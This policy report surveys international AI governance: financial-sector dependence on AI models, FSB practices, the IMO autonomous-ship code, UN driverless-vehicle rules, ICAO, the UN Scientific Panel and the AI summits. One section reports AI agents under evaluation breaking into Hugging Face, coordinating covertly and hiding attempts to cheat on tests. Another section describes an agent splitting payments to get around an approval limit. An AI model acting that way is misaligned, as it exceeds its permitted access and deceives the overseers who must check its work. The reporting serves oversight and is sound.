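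A model outage becomes dangerous for the financial system when many firms use the model for something they can't stop doing and can't replace it in time. A bank that uses a model to polish marketing emails can wait for it to come back. But suppose ten banks use one model to check payments for fraud, and each plans to switch to the same second supplier if it fails. Each plan may look sound to a supervisor who reads it on its own, but when the model goes down, the second supplier gets ten large customers within an hour and may not have the computing capacity to serve them.

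Even without an outage, markets could suffer if many traders ask the same model to interpret the same news, because they may all decide to sell at once. The FSB has found little evidence so far that AI-driven correlations affect markets. It cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, price variation and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that investors were using ChatGPT when they traded, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT made them behave alike.

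Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce one part of the risk, because a bank that keeps a copy on its own computers doesn't lose it when the developer has an outage. But if ten banks keep copies of the same model, they still share its flaws, and an attacker can study it for as long as they like.

In October 2025 the FSB thought that financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and using it little in critical operations. That may have changed since. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could run by themselves for hours, although the bank's chief analytics officer said that agents able to run for longer weren't ready because of security concerns.

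### How to measure the dependence

The FSB proposes indicators for each part of the problem. The table gives a selection, with the main weakness of each.

| What supervisors need to know | Possible indicators | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How critical the AI service is | Registers of critical AI services; AI suppliers named in banks' recovery plans | Authorities mostly rely on firms' own judgement |
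| How concentrated supply is | Number of critical services that depend on one supplier or a closely connected group; market shares in models, cloud, chips and data | Suppliers' own suppliers are hard to trace |
| How easily firms can switch | Cost and performance of rival models; estimated time and cost of a switch | Few authorities seem to have studied this in depth |
| How much of the system is exposed | Number of systemically important firms whose critical operations rely on outside AI; their share of the sector's assets | Needs reliable data on criticality first |

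The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms about their use of AI in 2022 and 2024. Outside suppliers implemented 33% of AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most frequently named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those named, up from 18%. The top three cloud suppliers accounted for about three quarters of the cloud suppliers named.

The 44% figure comes from asking firms to name their top three suppliers, so a bank that uses a model for one minor task may count as much as one that uses it for a hundred. It therefore doesn't measure the share of work that models do in British finance. Firms rated only about 16% of uses implemented by outside suppliers as highly material, and 12% of uses of foundation models, which are large pre-trained models. The direction is still clear, though the figures are two years old.

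Other surveys used different questions, so their results can't be combined into an international total. In the 2024 Swiss survey, more than 90% of respondents that used AI used generative chatbots from AI companies. Many smaller Swiss institutions relied entirely on outside suppliers for AI. Japan's financial regulator found that many firms bought AI from vendors, and that some used open-source options to avoid depending on a single vendor.

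### What voluntary surveys miss

In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board asked its members how they monitor AI. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on how firms use AI, but most of the reporting was voluntary. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data every year, and none did so more often. Just over a third of those with supervisory powers included AI reporting in their regular supervision.

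A hypothetical example shows how much a voluntary survey can underestimate banks' reliance on one developer. In a country with 20 banks, 12 answer the survey. Five name developer A as the supplier of a model they rely on, so the supervisor calculates a share of 42%. Another four use fraud software that runs on A's model, but they name only the company that sold them the software. Six of the eight banks that didn't reply also use A's model. The true share is 15 of 20 banks, or 75%. No bank has given a false answer, but if A's model fails, the supervisor will see trouble at 15 banks after expecting it at five.

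The FSB found versions of both problems. Authorities reported selection bias in voluntary surveys, and they struggle to monitor AI companies outside financial regulation. Those companies know who their customers are, but the surveys generally don't go to them. Definitions also vary. Some banks that buy and modify a model report it as the supplier's, while others report it as their own. If a bank downloads an open model, there may be no contract for the supervisor to find.

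A short compulsory question would help more than a long voluntary questionnaire. A supervisor could ask each bank to name, for every critical operation, the model involved, the company that trained it and the cloud service it runs on. FSB members suggested cutting surveys to a few valuable questions, and one authority credited simple questions for its very high response rate. Suppliers replace models so often that the answers would soon be out of date, so banks would also have to report important changes.

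Most respondents planned to collect more data, including through standardised reporting. But the authorities the FSB interviewed preferred rules that treat all technologies alike. Under such rules, a bank may have to report an important contract with a software company but not which language model the product uses.

### The twelve practices of October 2026

The FSB published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as a draft on 10 June, took comments until 22 July, and released the final edition on 15 October. Going from draft to publication took four months, much less than the IAEA's three years or more.

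The text's modest legal status made this easier. It sets no new international standard, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial markets, urged the FSB not to let the practices become prescriptive rules. The law firm Skadden still expects them to influence supervisors and advises firms to keep a central inventory of their AI (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). Such an inventory would also make the compulsory question above much easier to answer.

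Four of the practices cover firm-wide management, including the board's responsibility for AI. Six cover the life cycle of an AI system, from the choice of model to human oversight. The rest cover cyber and related technology risks.

The largest reported changes after the consultation were about AI agents. The FSB's draft suggested that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB dropped the phrase and now tells firms that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The FSB also says firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval.

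Suppose a bank lets an agent make payments of up to €10,000 and tells it to avoid delays. If a bill for €50,000 arrived, a new employee would probably understand that the limit is there to bring in a manager, but an agent might send five payments of €10,000. It would be better to base the requirement for a manager's approval on the total paid to one recipient in a week.

The practices have reached the fourth step, as final but voluntary guidance. Countries have had only seven weeks to write them into national rules and may be slow to do so. A review led by Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, found that countries delay FSB recommendations mainly for domestic reasons, because their legal systems, markets and political capacity differ. Quarles's group advised the FSB to begin with high-level principles when a risk is new and add detail as it learns more, according to Portfolio.hu's *Figyelmeztetést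 adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026). The AI practices fit that advice, but a general text gives national regulators less to copy.

Other supervisors have taken up parts of the subject:

- The Basel Committee, which brings banking supervisors together, covered generative AI in a 2024 report on digital finance. That July it also consulted on principles for managing the risks of outside suppliers. These apply to AI suppliers but are not specific to them.
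- IOSCO, the organisation of securities regulators, reported on AI in capital markets in March 2025. GFMA also cites a toolkit for supervisors that IOSCO published in May 2026.
- The insurance supervisors' association, IAIS, published a paper on how to supervise AI in July 2025.

The securities and insurance texts are probably more useful to a supervisor assessing an AI system. The Basel principles are more relevant to dependence on outside suppliers, which the committee still counted among its leading priorities at its November 2026 meeting, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

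### Models that find software flaws

In 2026 the FSB turned to models that can find weaknesses in software. At a meeting on 1 June, members discussed how the most advanced models could sharply increase cyber risk and noted that rushed fixes may add to the problem, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026).

Banks run a lot of old software, and fixing one program can break another that depends on it. Engineers normally test each fix before installing it. If a model finds hundreds of flaws in a week and attackers can use a similar model, the bank has to choose between leaving a flaw open and installing an untested fix that might stop payments. A cloud company faces the same choice, and its mistakes affect all its customers.

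On 31 August the FSB published a letter to G20 finance ministers from its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey. He called cyber risk the most immediate concern from advanced AI and wrote that it could undermine confidence across markets, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). He wanted firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once (The Record, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

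Bailey also asked governments to prioritise support for the safe release of models. Financial authorities can tell a bank to improve its backups, but few have any power over the company that decides when to release a model. FSB (2026) says only that the FSB is looking at what it can do within its mandate. The FSB has since made AI one of its priorities for 2027, and its final work programme is due early that year.

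The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, went further on 19 November, when it announced on-site inspections of banks' cybersecurity and of how they manage supplier risks. ABC Color's *El BCE advierte a bancos que el impacto de los conflictos tardará* (2026) reports that ECB supervisors will also assess how banks are responding to AI-based cyber threats. The inspections will let the ECB ask banks which models their critical operations depend on and check the answers on site. But they rest on the ECB's own powers, so they don't show that anyone has applied the FSB's practices.

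## International rules for automated ships, road vehicles and aircraft

The AI texts from WHO and the FSB are only advice, but transport has long had international bodies that make binding rules, because each country must decide whether to admit ships, cars and aircraft from the others. These bodies have made very different amounts of progress on AI. The IMO has adopted a voluntary code for autonomous ships. A UN forum has voted for a binding regulation on driverless vehicles, but it is not yet in force. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, discussed AI at length in 2025 and left its Council to decide what to do.

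### The code for autonomous ships

Many shipping rules assume that people are on board. The international collision rules, for example, require every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing", and it isn't obvious how a crewless ship would do that. In 2018 three IMO committees, on safety, law and port formalities, began to examine how their treaties would apply to autonomous ships, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). The safety committee finished its review in 2021 and then wrote a single new code.

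IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships in May 2026, according to the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code covers large cargo ships on international voyages. It took effect on 1 July and will stay voluntary for at least two years (IMO, 2026). While it is voluntary, flag states can choose whether to apply it, but existing treaties still bind their ships either way.

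Part of the code is "goal-based", meaning it specifies a result and lets the designer choose how to achieve it. For example, a goal-based rule might require a ship to detect a fishing boat early enough to steer around it, and the designer could use radar, cameras with AI, or both. An ordinary rule might instead require two radars of a certain type.

The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* explains that the code covers both remotely controlled and autonomous ships, even those with a crew on board. An advanced draft counted a ship as autonomous if its systems could demonstrably run without human help. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* reports that crew members and remote staff should be able to interpret the system's output, check its decisions and override it.

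The committee put off several hard questions, including whether a remote operator who controls a ship from an office on land needs the same training as an officer on the bridge. Under the code, a flag state "may" consider the existing training standards for remote operators. It may also treat the office as directly associated with the ship's bridge, although one delegation argued that nobody had enough experience of such offices to decide that. The committee plans to write guidance on training first and mandatory standards later. Saudi Arabia wanted the code to cover how people and automation interact, but the committee postponed that too.

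It postponed these matters to an "experience-building phase", in which the IMO will collect evidence from ships using the code before making any of it mandatory. The working group ran out of time to design this phase, so the committee asked for proposals for its next session, in December 2026. The code therefore took effect at least five months before governments could agree on what ships should report when something goes wrong.

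According to IMO, the committee aims to adopt a mandatory code in 2030 and have it in force in 2032. The two-year gap is the usual period under SOLAS's tacit acceptance procedure. Several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group also called 2032 ambitious, and it had no time to write the requests for the six sub-committees that will have to review the text. The earliest possible date therefore seems to be 2032.

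### Two agreements on driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN Economic Commission for Europe body that also has members from other continents, voted on rules for self-driving vehicles. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that the forum had approved the first global regulations of this kind. The rules consist of two texts with largely the same technical content but different legal effects.

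One belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals. If the Dutch authority approves a type of car under a UN regulation, the other countries that apply the regulation accept it without retesting it. The committee of the agreement's parties adopted the new regulation in June, along with 92 amendments that adapt older regulations to automated driving, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects the forum's papers.

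That vote did not bring the regulation into force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft, which is to be Regulation No. 185. It will count as adopted unless more than one fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest possible adoption date is the end of January 2027. Headlines that called the rules "adopted" in June were premature for this text. A country that objects can stay out even if the regulation passes, and one that agrees can still postpone applying it. UN vehicle regulations are binding in the European Union, as an EU decision published on EUR-Lex confirms.

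The other text belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China as members but does not include recognition of approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the EU and eleven countries, including the United States, China and Russia, voted in favour, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Under this agreement a single vote against would have blocked the text, so the result is impressive for a year in which IAEA members could not agree on any of their main resolutions.

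But a country that votes in favour only has to put the text through its own rule-making process, which may produce a different rule or none. China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. The US road safety agency is working on guidance and will take comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### What a manufacturer has to show

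In March 2026, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely less on pass/fail tests than on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in use (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). The drafts also don't set a single performance figure (Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)).

A rough calculation shows why road tests alone would not be enough. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres. A manufacturer would then need about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its system is no worse, according to the rule of thumb engineers use for tests without failure. This would take a thousand test cars three years if each drove 100,000 kilometres a year, and a major software update would restart the count.

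In a safety case, the manufacturer instead splits the claim that the vehicle is safe enough into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. One claim might be that the car stops for a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars at night. The manufacturer could simulate this 100,000 times with small variations, repeat 200 of the runs on a track with a dummy, and drive on public roads to look for situations that the simulation left out. It must also show that its simulator is credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. If the simulated car stops within 30 metres and the real one needs 36, the 100,000 simulated successes are weak evidence that the real car would stop in time.

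The audit covers the company's safety management system, meaning its procedures from development until long after the sale. Auditors might ask who can stop the release of a software update, or check whether an old complaint reached the engineers. A good audit gives an authority some reason to believe that the company will notice and fix faults that the safety case missed but, like a certificate for an AI management system, it does not show that the product works.

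After the sale, the manufacturer has to report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities. This could produce evidence much faster than testing, because 100,000 cars that each drive 20,000 kilometres a year cover 300 million kilometres in less than two months. The drawback is that other road users are exposed to the risk while the evidence is collected.

Those cars may also all run the same software, so one bad update could affect them all at once. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for failures across a fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This is one of the few proposals in any sector that directly addresses common-cause failure in AI. Adoption may be slow, because final drafts for the next round of amendments are not due until January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs).

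Mutual recognition also has a weakness. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether an authority that accepts another country's approval needs the expertise the regulation requires. The British representative replied that only the authority granting the approval needs it. This spares small countries the cost of hiring AI specialists, but it also lets a manufacturer take its safety case to the authority it expects to be least demanding, and the other countries that apply the regulation must accept the decision.

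### Aviation has the procedure but no AI standard

In principle, ICAO can make binding rules faster than either of the other two bodies. Under its founding treaty of 1944, the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a Council of elected member states adopts standards by a two-thirds majority and adds them to the treaty's annexes. A standard needs no ratification by national parliaments and takes effect unless a majority of all member states registers disapproval, normally within three months.

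States accept this because Article 38 lets them depart from a standard they find impracticable, as long as they notify ICAO of the differences between the standard and their own practice. ICAO then informs the other members. Suppose a standard required pilots to be able to switch off an AI autopilot with a single action, and one country allowed aircraft that need two. The country could keep its rule if it reported the difference. But other countries have to recognise its certificates of airworthiness only if its requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards, so its airlines could lose access to foreign airports.

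None of this work has yet produced a standard for AI. At ICAO's Assembly in autumn 2025, a committee reviewed five papers on AI from countries and groups of countries. Singapore and Thailand, with support from Canada, China and South Korea, wanted ICAO to take the lead on AI in aviation. Saudi Arabia suggested using AI to help write ICAO's own standards. Other states replied that it was too early for a regulatory framework and that ICAO should first develop a strategic vision, according to ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 20* (2025).

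The committee agreed that ICAO should study how regulators use AI. It left further action to the Council, depending partly on whether members provide extra money. The resolution it sent to the full Assembly is about "innovation" and does not mention AI, because the committee wanted a text that would not need amending whenever technology changed. Delegates who ask about progress on AI at the next Assembly, in 2028, will therefore have no paragraph to cite. This mandate is even weaker than the IAEA's, whose members explicitly asked its Secretariat to act on AI.

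Mexico Business News' *ICAO Assembly Adopts Global Frameworks for Aviation Safety* reports that ICAO will create a task force to develop ways of certifying AI. The committee's report on innovation mentions only existing expert groups and a planned "foresight exercise", so it would take a Council decision creating the task force to confirm this. Brazil made a narrower request, asking ICAO to promote regulatory sandboxes, and the committee agreed to include them in guidance where appropriate.

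Industry has tried to fill the gap. In 2019 SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI. Its main project, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, is a standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. Aviation authorities could accept the standard as one way to show that such a system is safe.

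The target date for ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. EUROCAE first aimed for the end of 2025 and held an open consultation on the draft that August and September (EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025)). By then, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) already gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the text as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The document's title has also become more modest, changing from a "process standard" for the "certification approval" of products that use AI to "considerations" for systems that use machine learning.

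The difficulty arises partly because aviation software standards, like nuclear ones, depend heavily on traceability. A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. The joint committee plans a separate paper for mid-2027 on the gaps its standard leaves for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

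The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, has gone further on its own. In the summer of 2026 it consulted on the third edition of its AI concept paper, which adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on operations where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA (2026)). However, the edition was still a proposal, and it is technical guidance from one regulator.

### How long the rules take

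| Rule | Work began | Text agreed | Earliest date it binds | Years from start to binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous ships (IMO) | 2018 | Voluntary code, May 2026 | 2032, or 2036 according to some states | 14 to 18 |
| Driverless vehicles (1958 agreement) | About 2016 | June 2026 | End of January 2027 | About 11 |
| Machine learning in aircraft (SAE and EUROCAE) | 2019 | None; draft due December 2026 | Only if an authority or contract requires it | Unknown; at least 7 to a voluntary text |
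| AI in aviation (ICAO) | No mandate for a standard in 2025 | None | No date | Unknown |

The starting dates are not quite comparable, because the IMO spent its first three years reviewing treaties. If the count starts in 2021, when its safety committee finished that review, the mandatory code will take 11 to 15 years, so rules for ships are coming no faster than those for cars. By either count, a binding international rule on automation takes more than a decade, even where governments and manufacturers want it.

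### Rules for a function and rules for a model

The new rules for ships and cars may have progressed because they govern a function, such as steering, without specifying which model performs it. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, praises the driving regulation for its "technology neutral" approach (University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026)).

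Work on the driving rules began about a year before researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The negotiators could keep going as the technology changed because the rules set out how a car must behave, such as stopping for a pedestrian, whatever software it runs. If the first drafts had prescribed how to test the image recognition software of 2016, the negotiators would have had to start again several times.

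The vehicle forum has also worked on AI as a separate subject. It discussed its first paper on this in June 2018 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence and vehicle regulations* (2018)). More than five years later it was still reviewing a draft resolution, which would only make recommendations, such as that developers validate AI systems before deployment (GlobalAutoRegs). The forum thus produced a binding text on automated driving but only draft advice on AI. This comparison is rough, because the resolution was never meant to be binding and far more people worked on the driving rules.

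Technology-neutral wording is not enough to create a usable rule. ICAO's innovation resolution favours no technology, but it also governs no specific function, so aircraft manufacturers have nothing to comply with. According to Mexico Business News, the same Assembly called for faster rules on remotely piloted aircraft, which are a specific kind of machine with a specific job.

Commercial interest probably matters at least as much. Manufacturers feared that one country would shut out vehicles developed for another (CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*), so they had a strong reason to help write common rules. Ships cross borders every day, but a nuclear plant almost never does, so its owner gains much less from an agreement with foreign regulators. This difference could explain much of the gap between transport and nuclear energy, regardless of how the rules are worded.

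The driving rules also address AI models to some extent. In December 2025, car and parts manufacturers asked for clarification of a statement on the use of AI in the draft global text (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025)). According to another paper on the forum's work, safety systems do not learn while on the road, and engineers must validate a retrained model again as a new version (GlobalAutoRegs).

Even a function as familiar as driving can be difficult to define. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". Some other experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to explore the idea further.

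The explanation seems about half right. Writing rules for a function lets governments agree without first settling how to test AI, and it keeps the text from going out of date. But these rules leave open whether the model can be trusted. The manufacturer has to answer that in the safety case, and the authority may have few people able to judge the answer.

### Models that only give advice

The driving regulation covers whatever does the driving, so it would apply to a language model that drove a car. No automated driving rule covers a language model that tells a mechanic how tightly to bolt on a wheel, though its mistakes can also damage cars. If it gives 150 newton metres when the manual specifies 105, the mechanic may damage the bolts on every car he services that week.

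Similarly, the new code for autonomous ships does not apply when an engineer on an ordinary cargo ship asks a chatbot why a fuel pump is vibrating. South Korea gave the IMO committee a paper on AI that supports maintenance by seafarers, remote operators and inspectors. The committee noted the paper and passed it to the group that was to design the experience-building phase.

In aviation, the nearest international text concerns information overload in digital cockpits. Saudi Arabia raised the problem, and the Assembly's technical commission proposed that states and ICAO should promote designs that prevent it, along with training against automation-related risks (ICAO's *Report of the Technical Commission on Agenda Item 24* (2025)). This could help if an AI assistant fills the screen with text in an emergency, but not if its advice is short, clear and wrong. EASA's concept paper is more relevant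 because its lowest level covers AI that assists a person.

The traditional view is that an advisory tool needs no approval because the pilot or mechanic remains responsible. That works as long as people check the advice against an approved manual, but less well once the assistant has been right 200 times in a row and they have stopped checking. Nuclear regulators worry about the same excessive trust in control rooms. Rules for giving advice are also much harder to write than rules for steering, because advice has no clear limits and a bad answer may not cause harm until months later. A narrower function, such as finding the approved manual page for a given part number, would be easier to test and regulate.

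As a small first step, a maritime authority could propose an extra question for the experience-building phase's reporting form, without needing a new mandate. The question would ask whether anyone involved in an incident had relied on advice from an AI system. The working group that the IMO plans to reconvene in December 2026 is due to draw up the form, and it has the Korean paper on its list. The answers would come only from ships that use the new code, so the form would still miss chatbot use in the engine room of an ordinary cargo ship.

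## Agreements on AI that cover all sectors

Forums that deal with AI as a whole could cover cases that sector rules do not, because their members discuss models and developers directly. For example, a chatbot that advises a ship's engineer falls outside the new transport rules, and a maritime authority has no power over the company that trained it. Since 2023 these forums have produced several declarations, a scientific panel, joint tests of models, a reporting scheme for developers and one treaty, which is not yet in force.

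### The UN's mandate and its Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly adopted general principles on safe, secure and trustworthy AI in March 2024. To organise more detailed work, it set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits both bodies to non-military AI, which leaves AI in nuclear weapons systems to other resolutions. The Assembly asked the UN Secretariat to support the two bodies within existing resources and encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute.

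The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Two members come from the United States, two from China, and one each from Russia and Iran. Candidates must also disclose conflicts of interest, which matters because one member is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

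The Panel released a preliminary report, mainly about general-purpose AI, on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that task-specific AI is easier to govern where mistakes are dangerous. For example, an AI system that diagnoses a disease fits existing medical rules, while general-purpose models are better suited to paperwork. The members also want evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. The nuclear regulators similarly warned that a fire-detection camera may work in one building and fail in another.

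The report's findings on old software are the most useful for critical infrastructure. Advanced models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tests had run 5 million times. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Power stations and hospitals, like banks, can't easily install 400 fixes a month.

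However, energy is not one of the report's seven domains. The Panel's ideas for sector briefs cover space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets.

The report gives the views of specialists, not those of the UN or any government. The members broadly agree with it but need not endorse every point. They call the existing venues for talks between AI developers and governments "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and suggest adding a permanent UN platform. Their list of venues includes the AI summits and standards bodies but none of the forums for shipping, aviation, medicine or nuclear energy, although the shipping and road vehicle forums have progressed further than most of the venues listed.

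### The breach at Hugging Face

The Panel's first brief was about an incident between May and July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They coordinated through an internal software tool not designed for this purpose, and some hid their attempts to cheat in cybersecurity tests.

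Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's two chairs, said that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal the developers did not intend, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel's immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Panel's more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions.

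Safety engineers can't rely as much on barriers failing independently if an AI agent, unlike a broken pump, might look for ways around them. Suppose a system has two barriers, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if every trick that gets an agent past the first barrier also works on the second, both fail together once in 100 demands. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member, named aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as fields that already have useful methods, such as incident reporting and layered safeguards. She warned that these may not be enough as agents become more capable.

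The Panel published the brief on 21 September as an unedited advance version, about two months after the incident ended. A committee of governments would probably have taken longer to agree on a text. On the same day, several members warned against apocalyptic language about AI. Bengio said people should separate what scientists know from plausible extrapolations, which experts still disagree about.

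### What governments wanted in Geneva

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The General Assembly allows the Dialogue at most two days a year. If each delegation spoke for three minutes, the speeches alone would take more than eight hours.

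The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means the training, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July. The submissions came from people and organisations that chose to write, so these figures don't measure world opinion.

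The governments' answer may still be compatible with support for safety. The Panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and a regulator with no staff who can test a model will struggle to write rules for it. But a government can also devote an entire capacity-building programme to using more AI. Capacity-building is also easier to agree on because it places no demands on the companies that build the models.

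The formal outcome was an 18-page summary by the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

- the promise of AI and its wider effects on society
- unequal access to technology and skills
- human rights, especially the protection of children
- international cooperation

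The safety of AI systems isn't a separate area, although the meeting included a session of almost three hours on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The UN's computing centre and its disaster risk office led it, according to a transcript, United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Neither regulates an industry.

This is a chair's summary, so the 163 delegations have not endorsed any shared principles. The co-chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

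The next session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have a harder task, because they must consult governments and get them to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". If governments endorse the final text, these understandings could take the UN's new process to the third step. A government that wants critical infrastructure among the priorities can propose it in the consultations without a new mandate. This opportunity may be brief, because in September 2027 the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both bodies, and may then decide whether they continue.

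### Four summits and the companies' promises

The AI summits began two years before the UN Panel existed, and a different group of countries signed each time.

| Summit | Who signed | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, UK, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Identify the risks of the most advanced models together and base policies on them |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration; 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement; China signed neither | Cooperate through safety institutes and work on thresholds for severe risks |
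| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China; the United States and the UK declined | Promote access to AI, trustworthy AI and sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Spread the benefits of AI and cooperate voluntarily, including on secure and trustworthy AI |

The summit texts became broader and contained less about the dangers of the most advanced models. At Bletchley, governments wrote that such models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. In Seoul, ministers planned to prepare proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds. More countries signed in New Delhi than at any earlier summit, probably in part because they had to commit to less.

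One lasting result of Bletchley was that the countries there commissioned the expert reports that led to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the UN Panel cites in its own report.

The most specific promises came from companies. In Seoul, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each company promised to define what level of severe risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Four more companies joined later.

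Many of them did publish such frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The UN Panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed the developers' own thresholds. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model because of the model's ability to find software flaws.

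But each company sets its own threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, and can change the framework later. One developer might consider a model too dangerous once it can break into a small company's network, while another waits until it can break into a bank's. Both could keep their promises while releasing very different models. The evaluations companies use to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold can also cause harm. OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments, and its agents caused the breach at Hugging Face during an evaluation.

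In New Delhi, developers made two milder promises, to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve tests in more languages. Both could help regulators, but neither limits what a company may release.

### A call for a body like the IAEA

On 21 September 2026, the day the Panel published its brief, Finland and Norway launched a more demanding text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier models are the most advanced ones. At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported the call, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Some news reports said 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

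SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져* reports that the leaders of 20 countries want mandatory tests before deployment, independent evaluation and joint reporting of serious incidents. They did not ask companies to slow down or pause development. The United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, did not sign the declaration.

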